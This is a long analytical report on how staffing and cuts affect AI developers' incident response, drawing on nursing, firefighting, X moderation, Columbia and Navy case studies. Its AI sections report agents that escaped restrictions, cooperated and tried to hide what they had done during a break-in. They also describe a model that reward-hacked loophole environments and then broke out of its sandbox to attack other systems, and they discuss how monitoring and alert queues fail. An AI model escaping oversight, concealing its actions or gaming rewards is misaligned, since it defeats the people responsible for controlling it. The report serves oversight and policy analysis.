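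David Robinson, whose criticism of OpenAI's safety culture came up in connection with the June alert, chose to leave the company. Tom's Hardware reports that he believes he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. He claims that AI developers work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear and aviation industries, even though a permanent loss of control could do greater harm.

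Redundancy means paying for people and equipment that are not needed on most days. A developer might have a second responder check any decision to let a suspicious run continue, or keep a separate way to cut off network access in case the usual tool for stopping runs fails. But an extra person adds much less protection if she has the same incomplete information as her colleague. On 27 June, a second security analyst might have given the same advice as the first responders, while an alignment researcher might have asked why the agents were cooperating. Robinson's argument therefore supports independent checks more strongly than it supports a larger safety department.

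### Lost people and lost capacity

Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Those departures alone don't prove that OpenAI became worse at responding to incidents, because many safety staff may have worked on long-term research and never answered an alert. By 2026, Kolter counted about 200 people working on safety, so OpenAI may have replaced as many people as it lost. But the two counts may define safety differently, and new employees lack the knowledge that experienced ones took with them.

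Stronger evidence would include unfilled shifts, alerts that went unanswered for longer after a departure, systems that lost monitoring, or repairs that fell behind. OpenAI has not published enough to check for any of these. The available evidence suggests that some of its capacity improved during 2026. A monitor detected the September escape within 15 minutes, and in November, after the dismissals, OpenAI introduced Control Room to stop suspicious jobs. But these improvements came after a serious failure, and the company might have made them sooner if it had kept the staff it lost.

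The evidence on other developers is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had not answered the survey, so it may have safety staff whose work outsiders cannot see, but it has given the public little reason to think so. Meta named one team for preparedness, alignment and red teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses), and another for AI security. It also said it would update its published risk report if a model were involved in a major incident. Neither disclosure shows whether anyone at Meta is on call.

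A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, with severe warnings about where the technology was heading. His resignation is evidence of concern inside the company, but not of a smaller response team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. A company can do this without cutting its response staff, though it may leave them less sure that managers will support a costly halt.

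OpenAI's problems are better documented than those of its competitors, partly because it published a detailed report, gave METR access and has had several former employees speak publicly. The difference in documentation does not mean that its competitors have more capacity to respond to incidents.

### What the law requires

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice includes a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code, management should make sure that the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum, so two companies with very different staffing could both claim to comply.

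Its reporting duties are more precise. Signatories must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks until it is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, so a company needs investigators who can work on one incident for weeks while other staff handle new alerts.

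California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026), allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

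| Duty | Time limit | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, resources | None | Appropriate staff and compute, with no set amount |
| EU code, most severe incidents | 2 days | Investigators and lawyers available at weekends |
| EU code, least severe incidents | 15 days | Staff in office hours, then weeks of follow-up |
| SB 53, response framework | None | A published plan |
| SB 53, ordinary critical incidents | 15 days | Staff in office hours |
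| RAISE Act, ordinary critical incidents | 72 hours | Some weekend cover |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | 24 hours | On-call cover every day |

Even the 24-hour reporting deadline does not require anyone to watch for incidents at night. Suppose an alert waits from 18:00 on Friday until Monday morning, as it could under OpenAI's paging rules, and a responder recognises an incident at noon. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has until noon on Tuesday to report it. Otherwise, the deadline is Thursday in New York and 15 days after recognition in California. The developer can meet all these deadlines even though the agent was active for 66 hours before anyone recognised the incident.

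A developer could postpone its reporting deadlines by looking less closely for incidents. New York's wording makes this slightly harder, because once a responder has read enough to suspect an incident, the developer cannot delay the report by putting off a formal decision. But if nobody opens the alert, the developer has probably not learned anything that would start the reporting period.

The two state laws also cover fewer incidents than their name for them suggests. A critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

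- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so its best chance of being reportable would be as a case of deception. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether this counted as deception against OpenAI's controls and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. If it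 did have to report the break-in, California's 15-day deadline would not have included the nine days OpenAI took to recognise it.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on advanced AI safety, in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. The endorsements do not commit either company to a particular number of incident responders.

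In August 2026, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor their most advanced models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would address the gap that let OpenAI's agents go unnoticed in July. OpenAI has an interest in the change because it was already paying for such monitoring, and its competitors would have to do the same. The proposal would still need a time limit for reading alerts, or a developer could pay for monitoring but spend too little on staff to respond to the alerts.

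## How has staffing affected response in hospitals, fire crews and online platforms?

AI developers publish too little about their incident responders for anyone to measure how team size affects response. Other fields have better measurements. Hospitals record what happens to every patient, fire services can burn a test house and time the crew, and an Australian regulator obtained staffing figures from X, formerly Twitter, for the months before and after a large staff cut.

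### Nurses and failure to rescue

Patients recovering from surgery may develop complications such as pneumonia or shock. Even a good hospital cannot prevent all of these, because many depend on how ill the patient was beforehand, but staff who notice them early can often treat them. A death after a treatable complication is called a failure to rescue. The rate of such deaths among patients with complications is a fairly direct measure of response capacity, because it is separate from how often complications occur.

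Aiken, Clarke and colleagues compared 168 Pennsylvania hospitals in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002). They asked 10,184 nurses how many patients each had looked after on their last shift and averaged the answers for each hospital. They then used hospital and death records to follow 232,342 general, orthopaedic and vascular surgery patients. About 23% had a major complication, and 8.4% of those died within 30 days of admission.

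Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death after a complication (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%), after adjusting for patients' age, surgery and existing illnesses, and for each hospital's size, teaching role and technology. Aiken and colleagues estimate that if every hospital had given its nurses eight patients instead of four, about 18 more of every 1,000 patients with complications would have died, with roughly half of those deaths coming from the increase from four patients to six. They tested for a threshold and found no sign that an extra nurse mattered more at one staffing level than at another. But nearly all the hospitals averaged between four and eight patients per nurse, so the study cannot rule out a collapse in care at 12 or 15.

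The study covers a single period, so it cannot show that staffing caused the difference. Hospitals with more nurses may also have had better surgeons or healthier patients. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death among all surgical patients before adjustment and 7% after. Unmeasured differences might explain some of the remaining 7%. The measure of rescue is also rough, because the researchers assumed that anyone who died had suffered a complication, even if the records listed none. Some of those patients may have been beyond help.

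The evidence from Queensland is stronger because a law changed staffing there. In 2016 the Australian state set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for some of its public hospitals. The ratios were one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night, according to the Hartmann Science Center, a company-run research site. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that did not. They had data on 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it, according to HealthDay (2021).

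The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with nurse-to-patient ratios and rose by 7% in the others. The rise could have been chance, but the difference between the two groups probably was not, because their confidence intervals do not overlap. A reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, almost exactly the Pennsylvania figure.

This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group and not for another. Both groups worked in the same state over the same two years, so a bad flu season should have affected both. But the government did not choose the hospitals at random, and those it chose may have been improving for other reasons. The study also counted all deaths instead of failures to rescue, and slides from Queensland Health show that it covered only adults on general medical and surgical wards. *The Lancet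 finds Queensland ratios have saved both lives and money*, an article in the nurses' union magazine The Lamp, calls the evidence "unequivocal", which is too strong. The article also reports the study's finding that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. A budget that counts only wages would miss those savings.

### Short-staffed days

Annual averages are little use for judging how a hospital copes with a bad weekend. Two English studies are more useful because they compare each ward's staffing with its own usual level, so lasting differences between wards do not distort the results. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (2018) followed 138,133 patients and found that each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average raised the hazard of death (the risk of dying at any given moment) by 3%. When each nurse had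 to admit over 25% more patients than usual, the hazard rose by 5%. Sudden increases in workload and shortages of nurses therefore seem to cause similar harm.

*Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (2025) covered 626,313 admissions in four English hospital groups and found a larger increase in the hazard, 8% for each short-staffed day among the first five. At that rate, five such days in a row would raise the hazard by 46%. The shortages were modest, averaging about 1.15 hours of nursing care over those five days for patients who experienced understaffing. The size of the effect remains uncertain, given the gap between 3% and 8%, but both studies found an effect in the same direction as the Pennsylvania study.

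*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reports a much larger estimate from Catalonia. It compared the nursing hours that 183,085 patients needed with the hours their hospitals provided. Patients whose wards covered more than 90% of the need had a 59% lower risk of death than the other patients. Staffing alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference, because sicker patients are more likely to die and also need more nursing, so the same number of nurses covers a smaller share of their need.

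### Timing fire crews

Researchers can test the effect of crew size by setting fires in an empty house, whereas deliberately understaffing hospital wards to measure the effect on deaths would be unethical. Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues (2010) ran such a fire experiment for NIST in a two-storey test house in Maryland, described in *Report on Residential Fireground Field Experiments*. They timed firefighters from two counties on 22 tasks, including connecting a hose, searching for occupants and raising ladders. Three fire engines, a ladder truck, a battalion chief and an aide attended each fire. The researchers varied the number of firefighters on each vehicle from two to five and the gap between the vehicles' arrivals, and ran each of the eight combinations three times.

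Safety rules barred crews from entering a house where the fire could engulf a whole room, so the team burned furnished rooms separately, with firefighters working only from outside. It then fed the crews' timings into a computer model, which estimated how much poisonous gas a person trapped in an upstairs bedroom would have breathed before rescue. The table gives times from ignition, with the first engine arriving after six and a half minutes. The rescue times include an assumed minute from the start of the search to the person's removal.

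| Firefighters per vehicle | People at the scene | Water on the fire | Rescue from the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 min 26 s | 12 min 47 s |
| 3 | 14 | 11 min 24 s | 9 min 3 s |
| 4 | 18 | 11 min 11 s | 9 min 10 s |
| 5 | 22 | 10 min 33 s | 8 min 57 s |

Crews with three firefighters on each vehicle made the rescue nearly four minutes sooner than crews with two, but adding a fourth and fifth made almost no further difference to the rescue time. A third firefighter cut the time to finish all 22 tasks by about two minutes and a fourth cut it by another five, while a fifth saved no more time. Water reached the fire a little sooner with each increase in crew size.

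Some of the gains come in jumps partly because each ladder in the experiments took two people to raise. Suppose a crew must raise four ladders, and each takes two people two minutes. A crew of two needs eight minutes, and so does a crew of three, because the third person cannot raise a ladder alone. Four people can work as two pairs and finish in four minutes, but a fifth would not speed them up.

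Measured times for putting up ladders and opening windows roughly fit this pattern. Four-person crews were 30% faster than two-person crews and 25% faster than three-person crews, so adding a third firefighter to a two-person crew cut the time by only about 7%. A spare person can still do other jobs, so the third firefighter was more useful elsewhere.

US safety rules usually require two firefighters to wait outside, ready to help, while two work inside a burning house. A crew of four can meet this requirement as soon as it arrives, but a crew of two or three has to wait for another vehicle. Some firefighters in the smaller crews tried to save time by raising ladders alone, which risked injury and broke the rules of the experiment.

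Small delays also had disproportionate effects, because the heat from the modelled fires grew with the square of time. In a slow-growing fire, two-person crews got water on the flames 18% later than five-person crews and faced a fire nearly 40% larger. In a fast-growing fire, the gas would have incapacitated more than half of ordinary people before a two-person crew reached them. Even the largest crews would have arrived after the air became dangerous for children and the elderly.

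Crew size sometimes mattered more than early arrival. A three-person crew that arrived two minutes late would have rescued the person upstairs after 11 minutes and 3 seconds, well before a two-person crew that arrived on time. Similarly, an AI developer may gain little from faster monitoring if the people alerted cannot start work until colleagues join them.

The firefighters knew the layout of the house and where the fire was, and they worked in daylight. They were used to crews of three and four, so inexperience may have slowed the crews of two and five. The firefighters' union, which has an interest in larger crews, was a research partner, and its staff supervised the timekeepers. But the researchers compared the recorded times with video, which makes serious bias less likely.

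The results apply only to ordinary house fires. NIST later ran 48 experiments on fires in high-rise buildings, with crews of three to six. Crews of five and six were much faster than crews of three and four. A team large enough for a routine incident may therefore be too small for a severe one.

### X after the 2022 takeover

Online platform moderators do work that more closely resembles an AI developer's, since software and users send them far more warnings than they can study in depth. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its staff sharply. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later required X Corp, the platform's owner, to answer questions about how it handled hate. The company said it had cut its trust and safety staff by a third worldwide, including 80% of its safety engineers, and the moderators it employed directly by more than half, according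 to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* (2024).

The last figure makes the loss of moderators look larger than it was, because most moderators worked for contractors. X Corp reported that its directly employed moderators fell from 107 before the takeover to 51 in May 2023, and its contracted moderators from 2,613 to 2,305. The total fell by 13%. Over the same period, the company's response time rose by 20% for users' reports of hateful posts and by 75% for reports of hateful direct messages. The platform relied entirely on users to report hate in direct messages, so nothing else was likely to catch a message while its report waited.

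Musk defended the layoffs by saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. X also changed how it handles hateful posts, often limiting how many people see them instead of removing them. If software limits a post's reach quickly, a slower answer to the user who reported it may do less harm. This defence is reasonable for public posts, but it doesn't apply to direct messages, which have already reached their target.

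It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the loss of staff caused. X also reinstated thousands of banned accounts, changed its rules and lost most of its other employees. Users may have sent more reports, or ones that were harder to assess. The queue model suggests that a 13% staff cut could by itself cause a 20% delay in a busy team, but a rise in reports could do the same without any cut. Losing engineers may have mattered more than losing moderators, because engineers maintain the tools that sort reports. The company supplied the figures itself, and there was no comparison group. The figures are useful mainly because large technology companies rarely have to disclose both their staffing and their response times.

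### Cause and thresholds

The fire experiments give the best evidence that staffing changes response time, because the researchers set the crew sizes and kept the vehicles and tasks the same. But they measured only delays and used a model to estimate the harm. The hospital studies counted deaths, but none of them recorded how long a nurse took to notice that a patient was getting worse. It is therefore plausible that having fewer staff slows the response and that the delay leads to greater harm, but no single study observed both steps.

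Queensland's law is the best evidence that staffing affects real outcomes, followed by the English comparisons of well-staffed and poorly staffed days on the same ward. The Pennsylvania study would be weak evidence alone, but it is more convincing because later studies with better designs agree with it. X's figures are also consistent with an effect of staffing, but they add little support because too many other things changed.

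The hospital results look gradual and the fire results look stepped partly because of how the researchers measured them. Aiken and colleagues averaged staffing over whole hospitals, so a hospital with an average of six patients per nurse may have had some wards with four and others with nine. Even if every ward had a sharp staffing threshold, results averaged over many wards could still change gradually. Nurses probably do watch patients gradually less well as they take on more of them, but lifting a heavy patient or restarting a heart takes several people at once, as raising a ladder does.

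AI incident response includes both kinds of work. Staffing mostly has a gradual effect on reading alerts, because each additional responder shortens the queue, but stopping an agent can require a minimum crew. The invented weekend incident required a responder, a researcher, a commander and an engineer. One person could fill several of these roles with enough training and permission. But if four different people hold them, cutting the rota from four to three may prevent the response from starting until somebody wakes the fourth.

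### Skill, equipment and organisation

The hospital studies partly support the idea that a small team of experts with good tools will outperform a large team without them. In Pennsylvania, patient deaths were related to the number of registered nurses but had no detectable relation to the numbers of less qualified nurses and unlicensed assistants. The 2018 English study found higher mortality both when nursing assistants were scarce and when there were unusually many of them. The extra assistants need not have caused any harm, since wards may call them in when they have difficult patients or too few nurses, but they do not seem to have been a substitute for nurses.

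*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) linked staff rotas to patient records in three hospitals run by one NHS organisation to examine the role of skill. An extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with about 10% lower odds of a patient dying, and a senior nurse had roughly twice the effect of a junior one. The study found no such benefit from support workers or from agency nurses, whom hospitals hire for individual shifts. The main result was only just statistically significant, so the exact figures are uncertain. Agency nurses have the same qualification as permanent ones, so the lack of benefit from their shifts suggests that knowing the ward and its routines also matters.

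The number of staff still appears to matter. In the hospital studies, having more registered nurses was associated with fewer deaths, and in Pennsylvania this remained true after the researchers accounted for a hospital's technology and teaching role. The fire experiments kept equipment and tactics the same, and technical experts divided the work to suit each crew size, so poor planning is unlikely to explain the smaller crews' slower times. The experiments did not compare crews by skill, so they could not show whether three excellent firefighters would outperform five average ones.

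Better equipment can reduce the number of people a crew needs. If one person could safely raise a ladder, the third firefighter would be much more useful. OpenAI's Control Room, which lets a monitor end a research job without waiting for a person, may similarly reduce the number of people needed for containment. Someone still has to assess what happened and warn those affected, and the engineers who maintain such a tool are part of the response capacity. A developer that cut those engineers, as X cut most of its safety engineers, could keep every responder on its rota and still respond more slowly.

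### What applies to AI developers

The 7% figure for nurses does not transfer to AI developers. Nurses watch their patients themselves, while software does most of the monitoring at an AI company, and an agent can do damage in seconds that an illness might take hours to do. The idea of failure to rescue transfers better. A developer that tests powerful agents, however careful it is, will probably see some of them cross a boundary, so it makes sense to count separately how often a crossing harms somebody.

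Nurse-to-patient ratios also reflect workload, which a headcount does not. But Queensland sets a lower minimum at night, when most patients sleep and need fewer routine treatments. That would be a poor model for AI developers, because AI agents keep working overnight.

Surge capacity is slow to start, and the result for agency nurses suggests that even well-qualified outside investigators who have been briefed may achieve less than staff who already know the systems.

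## How do cuts affect an organisation in later months and years?

The nursing and fire studies measured what happens while a team is short-staffed. A cut can also do damage long afterwards, because a busy team keeps up by putting off the work that maintains its ability to respond.

Suppose a developer cuts its response team from ten people to eight. At first, the team takes a little longer to get to alerts. To catch up, it postpones a drill, leaves the repairs from the last incident half finished, and puts off connecting a new research cluster to the monitoring system. None of this causes trouble that month. A few months later, the unrepaired faults keep setting off the same alerts, and the new cluster is still unmonitored. A responder who is tired of the night calls leaves. She knew which alerts were usually harmless and which researcher to phone about each training run, and her replacement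 will take months to learn this. The others, already suffering from alert fatigue, raise the monitor's threshold so that they get fewer alerts.

A year after a cut, the incident records may make it look like a success. If agents caused 20 incidents in the year before the cut and the team recognised 80% of them, it recorded 16. If they caused 30 in the year after and the team recognised only 40%, it recorded 12. Incidents rose by half, but recorded incidents fell by a quarter. Partly for this reason, regulators in other industries avoid relying on incident counts and also track things like overdue maintenance.

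A falling incident count can also mean that the developer has become safer. To tell which has happened, a manager would need to check whether monitoring coverage and alert thresholds had stayed the same.

### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Repenning and Sterman explain why managers often fail to notice this kind of decline. They studied more than a dozen efforts to improve how companies worked, in industries from car making to telecommunications, and found that most of the organisations had fallen into what they call the capability trap.

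In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, or how much it gets done per hour. Capability grows when people spend time on training, maintenance and fixing the causes of problems. It declines when they stop, but not immediately. A team that skips this work therefore gets a "grace period" in which it produces more, because it has more hours for other work and its capability has not yet fallen.

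In a hypothetical response team, each member spends 30 hours a week on alerts and ten on repairs and training. At three alerts an hour, each clears 90 a week. When the manager asks for more, everyone moves eight of the ten hours to alerts, and output rises to 114 a week per person. But old faults now go unrepaired and assessment tools go out of date, so each person's hourly rate falls by 4% a month. By the sixth month, weekly output is back below 90. After a year it is about 70, even though each member still spends 38 hours a week on alerts and has only two left for repairs and training.

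To escape, the team would have to take hours away from alerts while it is already behind, so its output would fall further before it improved. Repenning and Sterman found that improving a simple process takes a few months, while a complex one, such as product development, can take several years. Few managers will accept a drop in output for that long, especially if they have misunderstood what caused the problem.

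Early results can mislead managers about how much slack their staff had. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers pressure staff to produce the equivalent of six more hours' work a week. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers conclude that all six hours had been lost to slacking, which overstates the true slack by a factor of three. When output later falls, they apply more pressure.

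Staff help to hide the damage that cuts cause. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meetings the "liars' club" because everyone hid their own faults and hoped somebody else's would be discovered first. Companies also promoted people who rescued failing projects over people who prevented failures. Either habit would be dangerous in incident response, where the only warning may be a small signal that nobody reports.

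The evidence for the trap is mainly interviews and company records from organisations that the researchers did not choose at random. The accompanying simulations show that the explanation is consistent, but the decline they produce follows from the model's assumption that neglected capability decays. The trap is therefore a convincing account of how a cut can do lasting harm, but the evidence does not show how often cuts do so. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the same pattern contributed to the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis and to problems in US health care. The abstract applies the idea more widely but does little to test it further.

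An AI developer may have a shorter grace period after cuts than a car factory. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear off sooner where products and staff change quickly. For example, a guide to investigating one model may be of little use with a model released a few months later.

### When interruptions pile up

An overstretched team can also fail within minutes. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) presents a mathematical model of how routine problems can overwhelm a crew that knows how to handle each one.

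The 2002 paper "Disaster Dynamics" starts from two disasters. At Tenerife airport in 1977, the crew of a KLM airliner dealt with a diverted flight, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and unclear radio messages. The captain then took off without clearance and hit another airliner, and 583 people died. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* had seven minutes to identify an approaching aircraft while fighting gunboats and coping with a jammed gun. They shot down the aircraft, which was a passenger jet with 290 people on board.

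In the model, unresolved interruptions stay on people's minds and create stress. Stress is the speed at which the crew would need to work divided by its normal speed:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\text{interruptions pending} \,/\, \text{time allowed}}{\text{normal rate}}$$

The crew normally resolves ten interruptions a minute. If 20 are pending and the crew wants to clear them within a minute, it has to work at twice its normal rate, so stress is two. A moderate rise in stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain point they make more mistakes and resolve fewer interruptions. More interruptions then remain unresolved, which raises stress again.

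Rudolph and Repenning tested the simulated crew with one-minute bursts of extra work. When interruptions arrived at twice the usual rate, the crew caught up. When they arrived at 2.2 times the usual rate, the crew at first worked faster, then slowed down, and by about the seventh minute was resolving interruptions more slowly than they arrived. It never recovered, even though the extra work had stopped long before.

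In Rudolph and Repenning's model, a team with enough people for normal work can still collapse after a brief surge. This can't happen in the Erlang model of waiting alerts, where responders always work at the same speed and a team with any spare capacity eventually catches up. Cutting staff makes collapse more likely. If cuts lower a team's normal rate from ten interruptions a minute to eight, its stress with 20 pending interruptions rises from 2 to 2.5.

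The exact tipping point depends on the numbers Rudolph and Repenning chose for their model, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many alerts its own staff could handle. The model's assumed link between stress and performance is also controversial. It comes from experiments in which mice in a maze were given electric shocks, and critics doubt that it applies as widely as psychologists have claimed. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for urgent work lasting minutes or hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the same pattern. Their model is therefore more relevant to a few hours of overload than to a year of understaffing.

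A responder can also close 50 similar alerts at once or pause the agents causing them, whereas the model's flight crew cannot ignore the control tower. She can pause the agents only if she has permission and the right tools.

### An invented backlog of repairs

A simple calculation shows why reversing a cut may not undo its effects. A hypothetical developer has ten people who repair faults found in earlier incidents and alerts. They can complete 100 repairs a month, and 90 new ones arrive. Each repair still open at the start of a month also leads to an average of 0.1 new ones that month, because an agent exploits the same weakness again or a temporary fix breaks something else.

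The developer cuts the team to eight, who can close 80 a month. In the first month, the backlog grows by ten. In the second, it grows by those ten again plus one more repair caused by the existing backlog. After *n* months the backlog is:

$$100 \times (1.1^n - 1)$$

If the developer then rehires two people, the team can close ten more repairs a month than the 90 that arrive. The backlog will shrink only if it is below 100, because at 100 the open repairs create ten new ones a month. It reaches 95 in month seven and 114 in month eight, so by month eight two rehires are no longer enough.

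| Month of rehiring | Backlog | Time for ten people to clear it | Smallest team that could clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 months | 10 |
| 3 | 33 | 5 months | 10 |
| 6 | 77 | 16 months | 10 |
| 7 | 95 | 32 months | 10 |
| 8 | 114 | Never; it keeps growing | 11, in 9 months |
| 12 | 214 | Never; it keeps growing | 12, in 14 months |

A manager who waits until month eight can still recover, but needs a larger team than before the cut. If each person costs $400,000 a year, having two fewer people for eight months saves about $533,000, and adding an eleventh person for nine months costs $300,000, so on wages alone the cut still saves money. If the manager waits a full year, the cut saves $800,000, but recovery takes two additional people for 14 months, which costs about $933,000. Neither comparison includes any harm the unrepaired faults cause.

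The result depends heavily on the assumption that each open repair creates 0.1 new ones a month. If the figure were 0.05, ten people could still clear the backlog if the developer rehired in month 14. If it were zero, rehiring would work at any time. A neglected fault at an AI developer can clearly cause another, but how often this happens is unknown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 simulated task environments with loopholes that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In later tests with simulated computers, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models behaved far less badly in the same tests. This was an extreme case, but it shows how leaving faults in a training process can produce new incidents.

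The calculation also treats all repairs as equal, while a sensible team would start with the faults that cause the most further trouble and leave some of the others unrepaired. It ignores overtime and random variation, and it has the backlog growing forever, although in practice the developer would eventually shut something down. Some of these omissions make the outlook too pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that rehired staff are fully productive on their first day, which makes the outlook too optimistic because experienced colleagues have to stop repairing things to train them.

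### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that August that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

The board found that over a decade the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. Past success had helped to justify the cuts. In 1995 a review led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, described the shuttle as a mature and reliable system and recommended handing more of the work to a contractor. The board thought this was a serious mistake, because the shuttle was still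 an experimental vehicle.

NASA had also come to accept foam strikes. The original design did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights and the shuttles kept returning safely, so managers began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an analysis but let the deadline slip until after Columbia's next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. An alert threshold can rise in the same way, without anyone deciding to accept more danger.

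NASA was also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. After the launch, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from organisations outside NASA, but managers did not pursue the requests.

Lost knowledge probably made the assessment worse. The engineer who estimated the damage had used the software only twice before, and the foam was far larger than anything the software was designed for. The contractor had recently moved this work from California to Texas, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

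The board's account therefore contains most steps in the decline described at the start of this section, including smaller teams, lost experience, accepted warnings and a good record that seemed to prove the cuts were safe. How much the cuts contributed is less certain. NASA had accepted foam strikes since the early 1980s and lost Challenger after similar reasoning about damaged seals, both well before the cuts of the 1990s. Pictures of the wing would have cost very little, and the managers who turned them down lacked curiosity, and perhaps time, more than money. The cuts explain the inexperience and the schedule pressure better than they explain the decision about the pictures.

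### The Navy collisions

Two US Navy destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017. Seven sailors died on USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on USS John S. McCain in August. Navy investigators concluded that both collisions were avoidable and that the crews had made basic errors, such as failing to keep a proper lookout or slow down in time.

The US Navy reduced the size of its ships' crews in the 2000s to save money. In May 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the smaller crews had lowered personnel costs, but that the ships' total running costs had risen, partly because sailors had put off maintenance. GAO also cited a 2014 Navy study in which sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week instead of the planned 80.

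Navy ships based in Japan also spent so much time on operations that they had no dedicated training periods. GAO warned about this in May 2015. By June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based there had lapsed, more than five times the share in the 2015 report. The Navy had allowed ships to keep sailing with lapsed certifications if they had a plan for managing the risk. This kept enough ships at sea in the short run, much as a factory can keep up production for a grace period after it starts skipping maintenance.

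The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, later blamed the McCain collision mainly on the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The crew had become confused about which station was controlling the steering. Several sailors on watch were on temporary assignment from USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. They were experienced, but the Navy found that nobody had properly trained them on the McCain's system, and they did not know how to use it in an emergency.

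The Navy case is better evidence of delayed damage than Columbia. GAO measured the working hours and lapsed certifications before or shortly after the collisions, and issued some of its warnings years earlier. The order of events also fits the capability trap, since the Navy first reduced crews, then deferred maintenance and training, and then had accidents. But the Navy was also sending its ships to sea more often, and a confusing steering system could have misled even a well-rested crew.

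The Navy changed its training and inspection of crews after the 2017 collisions, but did not solve its staffing problem. GAO reported in 2021 that the crew shortage had grown since then and that many sailors were still not getting enough sleep. In September 2024, it reported that the Navy's ships had nearly 14,000 fewer enlisted sailors than they needed, a gap of about 16%. In the same report, 63% of ships' second-in-command officers said that a lack of crew made it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea.

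These later figures make the simplest explanation less convincing. The shortage got worse in the first few years after 2017, but no similar pair of fatal collisions followed. Better training may have compensated for the missing staff, or the Navy may have been lucky. Either way, a staff shortage evidently does not lead to disaster within any fixed period.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by asking people to read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. He told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

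Investigators also tend to study the organisations that had accidents. Suppose 40 of a navy's 50 ships have lapsed certifications and two ships collide. Even if the lapses had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that both ships had them. Investigators who looked only at those two ships might conclude that the lapses were the cause. To test this, they would need to compare the collision rates of ships with and without lapses, but fatal collisions are too rare for a precise comparison.

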